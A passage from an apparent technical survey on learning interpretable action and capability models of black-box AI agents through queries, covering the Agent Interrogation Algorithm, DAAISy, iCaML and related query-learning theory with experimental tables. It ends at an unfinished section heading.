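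**The planning problem has a solution exactly when a distinguishing query exists (Theorem 1).** A plan that reaches the goal makes the two candidates give different answers, so the plan and its starting state form a distinguishing query. Conversely, if the candidates give different answers to some query, there is a first step at which only one of them can continue or their predicted states differ. Either event satisfies the planning problem's goal, so the query's plan is a solution.

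The proof considers one starting state at a time, and the program tried at most 60 per domain in the planning experiments. If the planner finds no distinguishing query from any of these states, one could still exist from another starting state.

**The algorithm rejects only candidates that contain a wrong entry (Theorem 2).** Suppose every entry in a partial model is correct, and two candidates extend it by filling the same place differently. If the agent completes a plan, and one candidate forbids part of that plan or predicts a conflicting final state, that candidate's new entry is wrong.

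The proof uses induction on the number of filled places. Since the candidates differ only in one entry for one action, a plan that separates them must end with that action. Before that action, the candidates predict the same states, which match the agent's states as far as the partial model covers them. Any conflict must therefore come from the new entry. The proof for each case uses the same kind of inference that Stern and Juba drew from traces.

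Every complete model below a rejected candidate contains the same wrong entry, so the algorithm can discard them all without losing the true model.

**Theorem 3: The algorithm always stops, and every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's true model.** It stops because the number of places is finite and it fills at least one in each round, either by rejecting candidates or by investigating a failed action. By Theorem 2, it never rejects the true model.

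Two models are functionally equivalent if they predict the same answer to every query of this kind, even if they are written differently. For example, one might include the harmless condition that SAM kept for load_truck (that the package is not already in the truck), while another might omit it. The manager may therefore receive several models that make the same predictions.

The proof of Theorem 3 relies on investigating failed actions, which requires a state where the agent can execute the action. If the agent never reached such a state while acting at random, the list won't contain one. This could easily happen with an action that requires long preparation, such as unlocking a safe with several keys. The proof sketch does not discuss this case.

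### How many queries the planning domains needed

Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten domains from the International Planning Competition. Each "black box" was a planning model that they knew but hid from the algorithm, so they could compare the learned model with the true one. They ran the algorithm on ten problems per domain and averaged the results. The table also lists the number of pal tuples, which is twice the number of facts times the number of actions.

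| Domain | Facts | Actions | Pal tuples | Queries | Queries as a share of pal tuples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 | 57% |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 72 | 48 | 67% |
| Miconic | 10 | 4 | 80 | 39 | 49% |
| Parking | 18 | 4 | 144 | 63 | 44% |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 | 31% |
| Satellite | 17 | 5 | 170 | 41 | 24% |
| Termes | 22 | 7 | 308 | 134 | 44% |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 1,476 | 370 | 25% |
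| Barman | 83 | 17 | 2,822 | 357 | 13% |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 | 27% |

In Logistics, the algorithm found the right model among more than 10^91 with 68 queries, and no plan in any domain had more than three actions. It needed fewer queries than there were pal tuples in every domain, presumably because one answer often settles several tuples, as the single loading did for the effects of load_truck.

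Generating each query took between 5 and 25 milliseconds in nine of the domains, so generating all the queries for Logistics took less than two seconds. Freecell, a card game, took 2.24 seconds per query, or about 20 minutes in total.

These conditions are favourable, as they were in the tests of SAM, because the algorithm received exactly the predicates used in the hidden models. Each irrelevant predicate in a real user's vocabulary would add pal tuples to fill. But an assessor with a simulator can at least change the truck's colour and try again, which a program that learns from logs cannot do.

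After a software update, the assessor could update the old model with the group's later method instead of repeating the interrogation. According to the group's project page, *Learning Interpretable Action Models Through Query Answering*, the work this method requires is proportional to how much the agent has changed.

### Comparison with learning from random traces

Verma and colleagues compared the algorithm with FAMA, which learns from traces by turning the learning problem into a planning task. They gave FAMA randomly generated three-action traces that included the initial and final states but not the states in between. They measured accuracy as the share of the true model's entries that were correct in the learned model, though this measure has its own problems.

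FAMA sometimes came close to the true model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as it received more traces, because it added spurious entries when the traces did not show enough of how the domain worked. Someone without the true model would not know when to stop adding traces. With the interrogation algorithm, they can tell how much work is left from the number of filled places, and under the theorems' assumptions the filled places are correct.

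FAMA also set up an incorrect planning problem for Logistics and ran out of memory on Freecell and Barman. It could not learn the correct model for Termes because it assumes that actions have no negative preconditions. Srivastava and Verma report that FAMA ran out of memory with 46 traces in the domain where the interrogation algorithm needed 134 queries.

In this comparison, the interrogation algorithm is more dependable than FAMA when FAMA learns from random traces. The two programs also learn in different ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage comes from choosing good questions. Running the same learner on chosen queries and on random ones would measure that, but the experimenters do not report such a test.

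### Agents that answer with images

Verma and colleagues also tested the algorithm on simulators that return pictures, using two grid games from PDDLGym, a collection of simulated planning environments. In Sokoban, the player pushes blocks onto goal squares. In Doors, the player collects keys to get through locked rooms.

They wrote an image classifier to test for each predicate. Marpally explains that the program divides the picture into grid cells and identifies their contents by colour or by matching them with stored images. The method assumes that the classifiers make no mistakes. Marpally also gave the starting model some predicates that only help to draw the picture, so the algorithm did not have to learn everything.

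The algorithm found the correct model for both games. Sokoban has 35 facts and three actions, which make 210 pal tuples, and the algorithm needed 201 queries on average over five runs. Doors has only ten facts and two actions, which make 40 pal tuples, but the algorithm needed 252 queries, more than six per tuple.

This contradicts the paper's remark that the experiments never required as many queries as there are pal tuples. In the talk, Verma and colleagues give different query counts, 217 for Sokoban and 188 for Doors, which both exceed the number of pal tuples for those games. Neither source explains why the figures differ, though the random starting states may be part of the reason.

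The algorithm can ask more queries than there are pal tuples. For each tuple, it can compare three pairs of signs for every partial model that is still possible, and it may need extra trials after a failure. In Doors, if only one partial model survived at each level, three comparisons for each of the 40 pal tuples would take at most 120 queries. At least 132 queries must therefore have come from additional surviving models or from investigating failures.

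Marpally's thesis suggests why failures could take so much work to handle in a game. The simulator rejects invalid states, such as one with no player or one where a square is both clear and occupied. When the algorithm proposes such a state as a starting point, the program reports that the agent completed zero steps, as if the action had failed. This can trigger an investigation even though the agent never attempted anything.

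The investigation is harder too. To rule out a fact as a precondition, the algorithm has to find a valid state in which the fact is false and the action still works. It can't just remove one fact at a time, because the resulting state may be invalid, and then the action's failure reveals nothing about its preconditions. Marpally notes that searching through all the states would take a lot of computation, and that without such a search the model may include spurious preconditions.

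This explanation is plausible for Doors, but Marpally does not offer it, and it can't be complete. In four other games that also reject invalid states, the algorithm needed 71% to 90% as many queries as there were pal tuples. Without a record of what each of the 252 queries was for, we can't determine the full explanation.

### When the assessor cannot reset the agent

The algorithm must be able to put the agent in any state a query requires. According to Marpally, the simulator must therefore generate random valid states, start from any given state, check whether that state is valid, and stay unchanged until the agent acts. Someone must also connect the agent to the algorithm. AAIR-lab's published code, *Agent Interrogation Algorithm (AIA)*, has a separate agent file for each simulated environment, and its developers warn that most of it is undocumented research code.

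Other methods choose experiments without resetting the agent. Srivastava and Verma describe two from 2021. One is OLAM, by Leonardo Lamanna and colleagues, in which the agent learns from both successful and failed actions as it acts. It then uses its current model to plan a route to a state where it can test an entry that is still uncertain.

GLIB, by Rohan Chitnis and colleagues, picks random goals it has not seen before. It plans for each goal with its current, possibly wrong, model, then corrects the model according to what happens. Under mild assumptions, the model almost surely converges to the true one for everything the agent can reach, but only in the limit, so the assessor can never be sure that learning is finished.

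Verma and colleagues object that Chitnis's approach requires much more of the agent, which has to come up with goals and find plans to reach them. However, the approach can work where nobody can edit a simulator to put the truck and the package in the right places. The robot then has to drive to each experiment itself and make its failed attempts in the real depot.

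## Which questions must the agent be able to answer, and how many are needed?

How much an assessor can learn, and how much effort it takes, depends on the kinds of question that the agent, or someone who knows it, can answer. In the Agent Interrogation Algorithm, the assessor asks only what happens when the agent executes a given plan from a given state. Other kinds of question would make the work much easier if the agent or someone who knows it could answer them. The number of experiments is also limited for physical agents, since a robot that has to drive to each experiment can take part in fewer than a simulated one.

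### What each kind of question demands

| Question | Example | What it demands | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan outcome | What happens if the robot loads p1 when the truck is at l1 and p1 is at l2? | An agent that can execute given actions from a given state | How many steps worked, and the state afterwards |
| Reachability | Can the robot get p1 into the truck from that state? | An agent that chooses its own actions | Whether it reached the goal, and one way of doing so |
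| Direct question | Does loading require the truck to be at the location? | A respondent who knows the rule and shares the user's vocabulary | One entry in the model |
| Request for a counterexample | Where is this proposed model wrong? | A respondent who can compare the proposal with the truth | One situation that the model gets wrong, or confirmation that there is none |

Plan-outcome queries are the easiest for the agent to answer, since it only has to follow the plan it is given. Answering a reachability query also depends on how well the agent plans, so a "no" may mean either that no plan exists or that the agent failed to find one. Reachability queries are therefore a poor way to learn preconditions, though they are a natural way to discover capabilities.

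A direct question, such as whether loading requires the truck to be at the location, is hard to answer from simulator runs. To answer yes, the agent must know that loading fails in *every* state where the truck is elsewhere, but each run tests only one state.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, worked out what questions like these are worth to someone trying to identify an unknown set. For an assessor who wants an action's preconditions, the unknown set contains all the states in which the action works. Two of Angluin's query types matter most here:

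- A membership query asks whether one particular item belongs to the set. The assessor puts the agent in a state, tells it to act and sees whether the action works.
- An equivalence query proposes a description of the whole set. The answer is either "yes" or a counterexample, which is an item that the description wrongly includes or wrongly leaves out.

A plan-outcome query with a single action is therefore a membership query that also shows the action's effects. A direct question about a precondition corresponds to Angluin's superset query, a question about whether a proposed set contains the whole unknown set. An assessor would need at most two direct questions per fact for each action ("must the fact be true?" and "must the fact be false?"), even if nobody had ever seen the action succeed.

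### Simulators that can start anywhere

Membership queries and plan-outcome queries assume that the assessor can choose the starting state. The simulator, rather than the agent, must support this, and not every simulator does. Angluin pointed out a similar difficulty with human experts. To ask a doctor about an X-ray with a particular combination of features, a program would first have to produce a realistic X-ray that shows them. Similarly, to start in a state with at(p1, l1) and at(t1, l2), the assessor needs some way to turn these facts into coordinates that the simulator accepts.

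*Autonomous Learning of Action Models for Planning* (Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern, 2011) studies a learner that cannot set the simulator's state directly. The simulator changes state only when the learner takes an action, so without outside help the learner can never visit a state that no sequence of actions leads to.

Irreversible actions also cause a problem. If the robot drops and breaks a fragile package while the assessor is testing how it unloads, every later experiment has to use a broken package. Mehta and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the states fall into separate groups, and that the agent can get from any state to any other in its group but can never leave the group. The learner has to model only the group in which it starts. Their guarantee doesn't apply to a world in which things can break, because the agent can't return to the state before the break.

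Many simulators fall between these two cases because they let the user save a state and return to it. The assessor can then experiment from any state the agent has already visited, and can reload a saved state after an irreversible mistake. But the assessor still can't experiment from states the agent never reaches, including the unusual ones that might matter most to a safety assessor.

### Why the first success is expensive

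Suppose the robot's success at loading a truck depends on four facts: whether the engine is running, the handbrake is on, the door is open and the ramp is down. Loading works in only one of the 16 combinations, and the assessor doesn't know which.

When an attempt fails, the assessor can't tell which of the four facts was wrong, so the failure rules out only one combination. In the worst case, 15 attempts fail and the assessor infers that the remaining combination is right.

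Angluin proves that no order of attempts avoids this. In the proof, an opponent who hasn't yet settled on a combination answers "no" for as long as at least two are possible. Each answer eliminates at most one combination, so with n facts the opponent can force 2^n − 1 queries, or 1,048,575 for 20 facts. Mehta and colleagues compare the problem to guessing an unknown password.

Suppose a log contains one successful loading, with the engine off, the handbrake on, the door open and the ramp down. The assessor starts from that state and changes one fact at a time. Loading fails with the engine running and nothing else changed, so it requires the engine to be off. Three more trials show whether loading depends on each of the other facts. With 20 facts, 20 trials are enough, compared with more than a million before.

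These trials also complete the list of effects. If loading still works after the assessor raises the ramp, the ramp's position is not a precondition. If the ramp is then down at the end, loading lowers it. The assessor could not have learned this from the original success, because the ramp was already down. One success and n further trials therefore identify the whole STRIPS entry for an action, if the simulator accepts every changed state. The assessor can often use fewer trials by changing several seemingly irrelevant facts at once, because if the action still works, none of them was a precondition.

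The worst case assumes that an action depends on every fact. If it depends on only three, and the assessor sets each fact true or false at random, one attempt in eight succeeds on average, no matter how many irrelevant facts there are. Random attempts work poorly when an action has many preconditions that rarely all hold by chance.

An assessor with both logs and a simulator is therefore much better off than one with only one of them, because the logs contain successes and the simulator can produce failures. The interrogation algorithm gets its first successes from states that the agent reached by acting at random. Its proof sketch leaves open the case of an action that needs long preparation, which is a password problem of this kind.

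### What a counterexample is worth

A counterexample can replace the log. If the assessor proposes that loading never works, any counterexample must be a state in which loading works, which gives the assessor the success it was missing.

Angluin shows that a learner using only equivalence queries can identify any list of preconditions over n facts with at most about 2n + 1 queries, or 41 for 20 facts. The method works like SAM but learns from counterexamples instead of recorded successes.

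Counterexamples matter even more when an action has alternative preconditions, for example if the robot can load a package when the package is light *or* a forklift is present. If there are n facts and m alternatives, none of which requires a fact to be false, Angluin's method needs at most m + 1 equivalence queries and m × n membership queries. For three alternatives and 20 facts, that is at most four proposals and 60 trials. If the respondent rejects a wrong proposal without giving a counterexample, the number of queries can again grow exponentially.

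The trouble is that a black box can't inspect a proposed model and point out a mistake. Angluin's substitute is to test the proposal on random cases and treat any wrong prediction as the counterexample. Suppose we want to accept a model only if it is wrong in at most a share ε of cases, and to run a risk of at most δ of accepting a worse one. As in the calculation for SAM, a worse model passes q tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q. The learner may make many proposals, so we allow a risk of δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second and so on, which add up to no more than δ. The number of tests for proposal i is then

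```
q_i ≥ (1/ε) · ( ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2 )
```

With ε and δ both at 5%, the first proposal needs 74 tests and each later one about 14 more.

That takes little effort, but it doesn't solve the password problem. In the example with 20 facts, the model in which loading never works is wrong in only one state out of 1,048,576. If the tests draw states evenly, it will almost certainly pass, since it is wrong far less than 5% of the time, but it won't help a manager who wants to load trucks. The result also depends on where the random states come from, just as the guarantee for SAM depended on the mix of recorded tasks.

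A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of remaining models, so choosing among the 7^108 possible models of the Logistics domain takes at least 304 such answers. The interrogation algorithm used only 68 queries because the agent answered each one with a whole state.

### Learning from raw experience or from a teacher

Walsh and Littman (2008), in *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions*, asked how many interactions a learner needs if it has to find out what its actions do by trying them. They reached three conclusions about STRIPS actions:

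- A learner cannot learn them efficiently in general from raw experience.
- It can do so if there is a limit on the number of preconditions an action may have.
- It can do so without that limit if a teacher provides solution traces on demand.

The limit helps because, if no action has more than three preconditions, the learner never has to get 20 facts right at once, as it would in the password example. A teacher helps in a different way, by providing a solution trace that supplies the first success.

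Walsh and Littman were also interested in web services, where an action can create new objects, such as a confirmation number returned by a booking service. Ordinary STRIPS cannot describe this, so they extended the language and adapted the learning algorithm that uses a teacher.

An assessor can sometimes get an example of a successful action from the agent itself. For instance, the assessor can give the robot the goal of having p1 in the truck, record how it loads the package, and then vary that loading in the simulator. The robot doesn't need to explain anything, but it must plan well enough to reach the goal.

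### Learning by acting on an optimistic model

Mehta and colleagues extended the positive result to a wider family of models, including ones in which an effect occurs only under a condition. Their learner has no teacher and acts in a fully observable world where every action has a fixed outcome. It has a planner that finds a plan whenever the learner's current model permits one.

The method starts from an optimistic model in which any action might have almost any effect. If the goal is to deliver a package to location l2, the planner might propose a single loading action that the model predicts will put the package at l2. The learner runs this action in the simulator, where the package ends up in the truck instead, and removes the rules that allowed the wrong prediction. It then plans again with the remaining rules.

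Mehta and colleagues explain why the model must be optimistic when it is uncertain. If it wrongly permits an action, the plan fails and the learner discovers the mistake, but if it wrongly forbids one, the planner never proposes it and the learner may never find out. SAM takes the opposite approach because its users can't tolerate failed plans.

In the first of two settings, which Mehta and colleagues call mistake-bounded planning, a user supplies the tasks and the simulator moves to the starting state of each one. A mistake is either a plan that fails or a report that no plan exists when one does. They prove that the number of mistakes is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem if each rule in the model involves no more than k variables. The proof relies on counting the rules, since every mistake removes at least one. With n variables of d values each and |A| actions, the number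 of possible rules is on the order of

```
|A| · Σ over i = 1..k of  C(n, i) · (d + 1)^(2i)
```

A polynomial bound can still be very large. The entry for load_truck involves three facts, so k must be at least 3. With the 18 facts of the Logistics domain as variables and six actions, the formula gives about 3.6 million rules. One mistake usually removes many rules, so the actual number of mistakes should be far lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. It also doesn't restrict when mistakes happen, so the learner could handle a thousand deliveries correctly and fail on the next because the situation is new.

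The second setting, *planned exploration*, addresses this. The learner sets its own tasks and finishes learning before anyone relies on the model. It looks for a state in which the current model predicts two different outcomes for the same action, plans a route there, and takes the action to see which prediction is wrong. It stops when it can no longer reach such a state. Mehta and colleagues prove that, under the assumption about separate groups of states, this takes at most a polynomial number of planning attempts.

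*Efficient Learning of Action Models for Planning*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, acknowledges that even a polynomial number of mistakes is not always reasonable, and gives the example of a program that learns to fly real helicopters.

The method aims for an "adequate" model, which contains only true transitions and enough of them to achieve every achievable goal of a given kind. One route to each place of interest is enough for someone crossing a city, but a regulator may need to know about the other routes. If a robot has two ways to get into a locked store room, an adequate model may list only one, and blocking that one would not keep the robot out.

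All these results also depend on the STRIPS assumption that preconditions have a simple form. If preconditions could be arbitrary Boolean functions, no method could learn them efficiently, assuming that certain cryptographic problems, such as factoring large numbers, are as hard as people think.

*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) extends learning by exploration to effects that occur only under a condition. It includes a proof that, without noise, the learned condition is no more complex than the simplest one that predicts every action correctly. The proof covers only the states that the agent can reach from the starting states of its tasks, so here too the unreachable states remain untested.

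### Starting from an older model

If an assessor modelled the robot last year, most of that model may still be correct after an update. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) presents DAAISy (Differential Assessment of AI Systems), a method for finding the parts that have changed. Its inputs are the old model, a few traces of the updated agent, a set of random states, and access to the agent in a simulator. The user's vocabulary must stay the same.

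Their example is a rover that collects rock samples. Before an update, it needs at least half its battery charge to take a sample. Afterwards, it needs a full battery. Mission planners who don't know about the change would struggle to collect enough samples. The action sample_rock changes as follows:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | equipped_rock_analysis, at, **battery_half** | equipped_rock_analysis, at, **battery_full** |
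| Effects | rock_sample_taken, store_full, **not battery_half**, **battery_reserve** | rock_sample_taken, store_full, **not battery_full**, **battery_half** |

Five pal tuples differ. The precondition battery_full has replaced battery_half. The effect on battery_half has changed from negative to positive, battery_full has gained a negative effect, and battery_reserve has lost its positive effect.

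DAAISy first compares the old model with the traces. Suppose that a trace contains one sampling by the updated rover, which starts with a full battery and ends with half:

| Predicate | Before sampling | After sampling | Old entry | What the recording shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| battery_full | true | false | no precondition, no effect | sampling makes it false |
| battery_half | false | true | must be true, becomes false | sampling makes it true and cannot require it |
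| battery_reserve | false | false | becomes true | sampling does not make it true |

The recording contradicts all three old entries, so DAAISy marks them as possibly changed. (The old entry, as written, would not have let the rover sample on a full battery at all, if battery_half means exactly half. Nayyar and colleagues describe the old requirement as *at least* half, which the entry doesn't quite express.)

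The recording can't show whether the action requires a full battery or the battery just happened to be full. DAAISy therefore blanks out the uncertain entries and questions the agent about them. If the traces contain the action, DAAISy takes a state in which the action worked, removes the fact in question and tries the action again. This is the procedure from the password example, which needs few queries. If the traces don't contain the action, DAAISy uses the interrogation algorithm's method to find a query that distinguishes two candidates.

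Nayyar and colleagues also give an example query in which the rover starts with a half-charged battery and tries to sample. It completes no steps, although the old model predicts success. That one answer shows that the preconditions have changed.

### Why lost abilities are harder to notice

The rover's update leaves evidence in the traces because it changes how sampling affects the battery, whereas an update that only adds a precondition does not.

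Suppose the delivery robot could previously load a truck with the ramp up or down, and now needs it down. The updated robot lowers the ramp before loading, so the log contains only successful loadings with the ramp down. The old model also allows this, so comparing it with the log reveals no change. Gained abilities are easier to detect, because one recording of the robot doing something the old model forbids is enough.

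The assessor could discover the loss by asking the robot to load with the ramp up. But without a reason to suspect loading, it would have to check every entry again, which DAAISy is supposed to avoid.

Nayyar and colleagues get around this by comparing plan lengths. They assume that the agent can be put into a mode in which it always finds a shortest plan. If the task is to load a package and leave the ramp up, the old model gives a one-step plan. The updated robot takes three steps, lowering the ramp, loading the package and raising the ramp again. Since the robot plans optimally, the longer plan means that it has lost some ability. DAAISy compares the two plans from the beginning, finds the first action in the old plan that differs from what the robot did, and marks every entry for that action. Here that is the loading action, and the queries then reveal its new precondition.

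This works only if the agent plans optimally, since a suboptimal planner might lower the ramp for no reason. Even with an optimal planner, the comparison can identify the wrong action. Suppose the old plan is to drive the truck to the package and then load the package. The robot could now lower the ramp, drive, load, and raise the ramp, which is as short as any plan that still works. The first action in the old plan that differs is driving, which hasn't changed, so DAAISy would question the robot about driving and could miss the change to loading. Nayyar and colleagues say that a differing action must have become inapplicable or changed its effects, but that doesn't follow when the robot can prepare early.

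### Updating compared with relearning

Nayyar and colleagues tested DAAISy on six planning domains. In each, the standard planning model played the part of the updated agent, and they produced outdated models by randomly changing some of its entries. DAAISy received a single trace of ten actions from an optimal planner. When half of the entries had changed, it needed the following average numbers of queries, compared with what the interrogation algorithm needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch:

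| Domain | Queries with DAAISy | Queries from scratch | Pal tuples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 6.5 | 15 | 20 |
| Miconic | 7.7 | 32 | 36 |
| Satellite | 9 | 34 | 50 |
| Blocksworld | 11.4 | 40 | 52 |
| Termes | 27 | 115 | 134 |
| Rovers | 61 | 316 | 402 |

DAAISy used between 19% and 43% as many queries, and it needed fewer still when less had changed. (The domains have fewer pal tuples here than in the 2021 experiments, so the query counts from the two papers aren't comparable.)

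The savings reduce accuracy. The interrogation algorithm eventually learns the complete model, while DAAISy can miss changes. For Gripper and Blocksworld, DAAISy's models were nearly accurate when up to 40% of the entries had changed. With more than half changed, they were at least 70% accurate in five of the six domains, and with every entry changed, at least 50% accurate in all six. For comparison, an outdated model with half its entries changed is 50% accurate before DAAISy asks any questions.

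According to Nayyar and colleagues, DAAISy always finds the correct value for an entry it has marked, so the errors are in entries it never marked. Their theorem guarantees that the final model agrees with the traces and the agent's answers, but not that the model is correct. The manager can't tell which unmarked entries are out of date. Nayyar and colleagues leave open how large a change should prompt the assessor to start again.

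Random changes are also an unusual kind of update because they are spread over the whole model, so a trace of ten actions is likely to encounter some of them. A real update might affect only one action, as the rover's did, and a short trace without that action could miss the change. If the vendor provides a changelog, it would help to record the actions it mentions.

Nayyar and colleagues cite an earlier method for handling outdated models, published by Bryce, Benton and Boldt in 2016, which tracks how a user's mental model changes. It assumes that the user can point out flaws in the learned model when necessary, which amounts to answering requests for counterexamples. Unlike a person, a black box usually can't answer such requests.

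Later work that questions a changed agent is hard to find. The closest recent research repairs planning models from examples. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines a repair as a set of small edits to a model's actions, and it poses the problem of finding suitable edits given a set of positive and negative plans. For an updated robot, someone would first have to collect those plans. The log would supply plenty of positive ones, but the assessor would probably have to get the negative ones by telling the robot to do things it can no longer do.

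## How can an agent's abilities be described when its actions are too fine-grained to explain?

An entry for load_truck helps the manager because managers already think about loading trucks. Many agents have no such command. The agent in the Zelda-like game, for example, has only its five keys.

For participants in a user study, Verma and colleagues described what the W key does. If Link, the hero, already faces up, W moves him up one cell unless a wall, a door or a key blocks his way. If he faces another direction, W turns him to face up without moving him. Someone could memorise such rules for all five keyboard keys and still not know whether the agent ever reaches the door.

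The effects of the keys are also hard to describe in the user's vocabulary, which has seven predicates for this game but none for the direction Link is facing. Pressing W in what looks to the user like the same state therefore sometimes moves Link and sometimes doesn't, which no STRIPS entry in this vocabulary can describe. The statement "Link can get to the empty cell above" avoids the problem, because an agent facing the wrong way can turn first.

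### What a capability description claims

The capability paper's algorithm, iCaML (interactive Capability Model Learning), produces statements of this second kind. It has no names for the capabilities it finds, so it numbers them. Capability c4 looks like this:

```
(:capability c4
  :parameters   (?player ?cell1 ?monster ?cell2)
  :precondition (and (alive ?monster)
                     (at ?player ?cell1)
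                     (at ?monster ?cell2)
                     (next_to ?monster))
  :effect       (and (clear ?cell2)
                     (not (alive ?monster))
                     (not (at ?monster ?cell2))
                     (not (next_to ?monster))))
```

A person would call this "defeat Ganon". If Link is next to a living monster, the agent can reach a state in which the monster is dead and its cell is empty. As with STRIPS actions, any fact not listed in the effects stays the same, so Link ends up in the cell where he started.

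The entry looks just like the one for load_truck, but it describes only what the agent can bring about, not which keys it will press or how many. It therefore covers both the case where Link is already facing Ganon and one press of E is enough, and the case where the agent has to turn him first.

### From recordings to candidate capabilities

The algorithm first gives the agent random tasks, each consisting of a starting state and a state to reach, and records the states the agent passes through. It doesn't need to record the keystrokes. It then runs the vocabulary's tests on every recorded state. Suppose that part of one recording shows Link in cell6, facing left, with Ganon in the cell above:

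| What the simulator records | What the user's vocabulary records |
|---|---|
| Link in cell6 facing left, Ganon in cell5 | at(link, cell6), at(ganon, cell5), alive(ganon), next_to(ganon) |
| Link in cell6 facing up, Ganon in cell5 | the same four facts |
| Link in cell6 facing up, cell5 empty | at(link, cell6), clear(cell5) |

The first two states have the same description in the user's vocabulary, so the algorithm keeps only one of them. That leaves a single change, from four facts to two, which the algorithm stores as a candidate capability. Facts that appear become positive effects and facts that disappear become negative effects, which gives the four effects of c4. If a fact was true before the change, the algorithm also rules out a precondition that it be false, and vice versa, as Stern and Juba did with traces.

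So far the candidate applies only to Link, Ganon and these two cells. To generalise it, the algorithm lists the facts in a fixed order and numbers each object when it first appears. In Verma and colleagues' order, Ganon is 1, Link is 2, cell6 is 3 and cell5 is 4. The algorithm then replaces each object with its numbered slot. If another recording shows Link defeating Ganon on the other side of the grid, the pattern is the same, so the algorithm merges the two candidates.

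Taken literally, this procedure would count every step Link takes as a capability, because each step changes the fact about which cell he is in. Yet the six capabilities that Verma and colleagues showed to users include "go next to the key", which can take many steps. Their program also accepts a list of properties that interest the user. It presumably uses this list to group steps together, but they don't describe the grouping.

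### Asking the agent to get from one state to another

Like other models learned from recordings, the candidates may still lack some effects and include coincidental conditions. The algorithm therefore considers the three possible signs for each place in each description, one place at a time. It uses the interrogation algorithm's planning method to find a query for which two versions give different answers.

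This produces a plan such as "go next to Ganon, then defeat Ganon", which the agent can't follow because it has no such commands. The algorithm gets around this in three steps:

1. It works out which states the plan should pass through, according to the current descriptions. Verma and colleagues call these states waypoints.
2. It turns each waypoint into a full simulator state, using the definitions of the predicates.
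3. It puts the agent in the first state and asks it to reach the second, then the third, and so on until the agent fails or finishes.

The agent uses its own planner or policy to get from one waypoint to the next. These are the reachability queries from the previous section.

Suppose the algorithm is testing whether c4 requires the monster, Ganon, to be alive. One version of the description requires Ganon to be alive, and another requires Ganon to be dead. The query gives the agent a starting state in which Link is next to a living Ganon, and the goal is the same state without Ganon. The agent succeeds, which would be impossible under the second version, so the algorithm discards that version.

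In a third version, it doesn't matter whether the monster is alive. To test this, the algorithm would need a state with a dead monster still in cell2. The game probably has no such state, because defeating Ganon removes him from the grid. If so, requiring the monster to be alive is redundant but harmless, like the condition SAM kept that the package is not already in the truck.

As with other reachability queries, a failure doesn't prove that the agent can't reach the state. The agent may have a fixed way of playing that doesn't pass through that state. An agent that always gets the key before approaching Ganon could fail a query for the opposite order, although it is able to do both.

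### What the four theorems guarantee

Verma and colleagues prove four theorems about the algorithm.

**Consistency (Theorem 1).** For every change of state in the recordings, as described in the user's vocabulary, the model contains a capability that produces that change.

**Maximal consistency (Theorem 2).** Adding another precondition or effect to the finished model would contradict something that an agent with the same recordings could do. That agent need not be the one being assessed, because the theorem covers every agent that could have produced the recordings.

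Theorem 3, the soundness guarantee, states that every capability in the learned model is realizable. A capability is realizable if, from *every* simulator state that satisfies its preconditions, some sequence of the agent's primitive actions leads to a state that matches its effects. For c4, this means that a winning sequence of keystrokes exists wherever Link and Ganon are next to each other, whichever way Link is facing.

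Theorem 4 (discovery in the limit) is the completeness guarantee. If the algorithm keeps receiving random recordings, and each capability has some chance of appearing in them, then with probability 1 the algorithm eventually finds every capability.

The fourth theorem doesn't specify how long this takes. If a capability appears in one recording in a thousand, the assessor needs about 3,000 independent recordings for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The theorem also doesn't cover capabilities that the agent never uses on the tasks it receives. For example, if a robot can force open a locked door but always takes the corridor instead, the assessor won't discover that capability by collecting more recordings.

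### What the theorems assume

The method shares two assumptions with the interrogation algorithm: every action has a fixed outcome, and the environment is fully observable. The game satisfies both, partly because Ganon can't move. If he moved at random, Link might walk up to him and find him gone, and a description with one fixed outcome would sometimes be wrong. Verma and colleagues dealt with random outcomes a year later, in the café-robot paper.

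The vocabulary must also be adequate, though in a weaker sense than before. The user's predicates must be able to express the *capabilities* with fixed preconditions and effects, but they don't need to capture everything about the game. Verma and colleagues present their method as one for imprecise vocabularies, such as this one, which lacks a predicate for Link's direction.

The proof of Theorem 3 relies on this when it generalises. After observing Link defeat Ganon in one place, the algorithm infers that he can do so anywhere the same facts hold. That inference would be false if Ganon were invulnerable in one corner of the grid and no predicate marked that corner.

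The remaining assumption, local connectivity, is specific to capabilities. One state in the user's vocabulary usually corresponds to many simulator states. Local connectivity means that the agent's actions can take it from any of these simulator states to any other, possibly through other states on the way.

Link's direction satisfies this assumption. The four simulator states in which he stands in cell6 facing up, down, left or right look the same to the user, and he can get from any of them to any other by turning. Suppose the recordings show him defeating Ganon from one of these states. From the other three, he can turn to match the recorded state and then do the same thing. The proof generalizes in this way from one recorded success to every simulator state that looks the same to the user.

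### A case where local connectivity fails

The assumption could fail in Escape, another game in the paper's experiments. The player pushes blocks into holes to clear a path to a piece of cheese. The vocabulary in the experiments records where the blocks are, but a user's vocabulary might cover only the positions of the player, walls, holes and cheese.

For example, a room might contain one hole and one block. In simulator state A, the block is in the middle of the room, and the player can push it into the hole. In state B, the block is stuck in a corner because the player can't get behind it to push it out. The player is in the same cell in both states, so the states look identical to the user. The agent can get from A to B by pushing the block into the corner, but it can never get back to A.

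If the recordings include a success from state A, the algorithm learns that the agent can fill the hole whenever the player is in that cell. The agent can't do this from state B, so the capability isn't realizable. Queries wouldn't reliably reveal the mistake, because the answer depends on where the simulator happens to put the block when the algorithm turns a waypoint into a full state.

The same thing happens whenever the vocabulary omits something that the agent can use up or damage but can't restore, such as the battery charge of a delivery robot without a charger. Verma and colleagues don't describe a test for local connectivity, and an assessor would find it hard to devise one because the vocabulary hides the relevant differences.

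### Does "can" mean that the agent will manage it?

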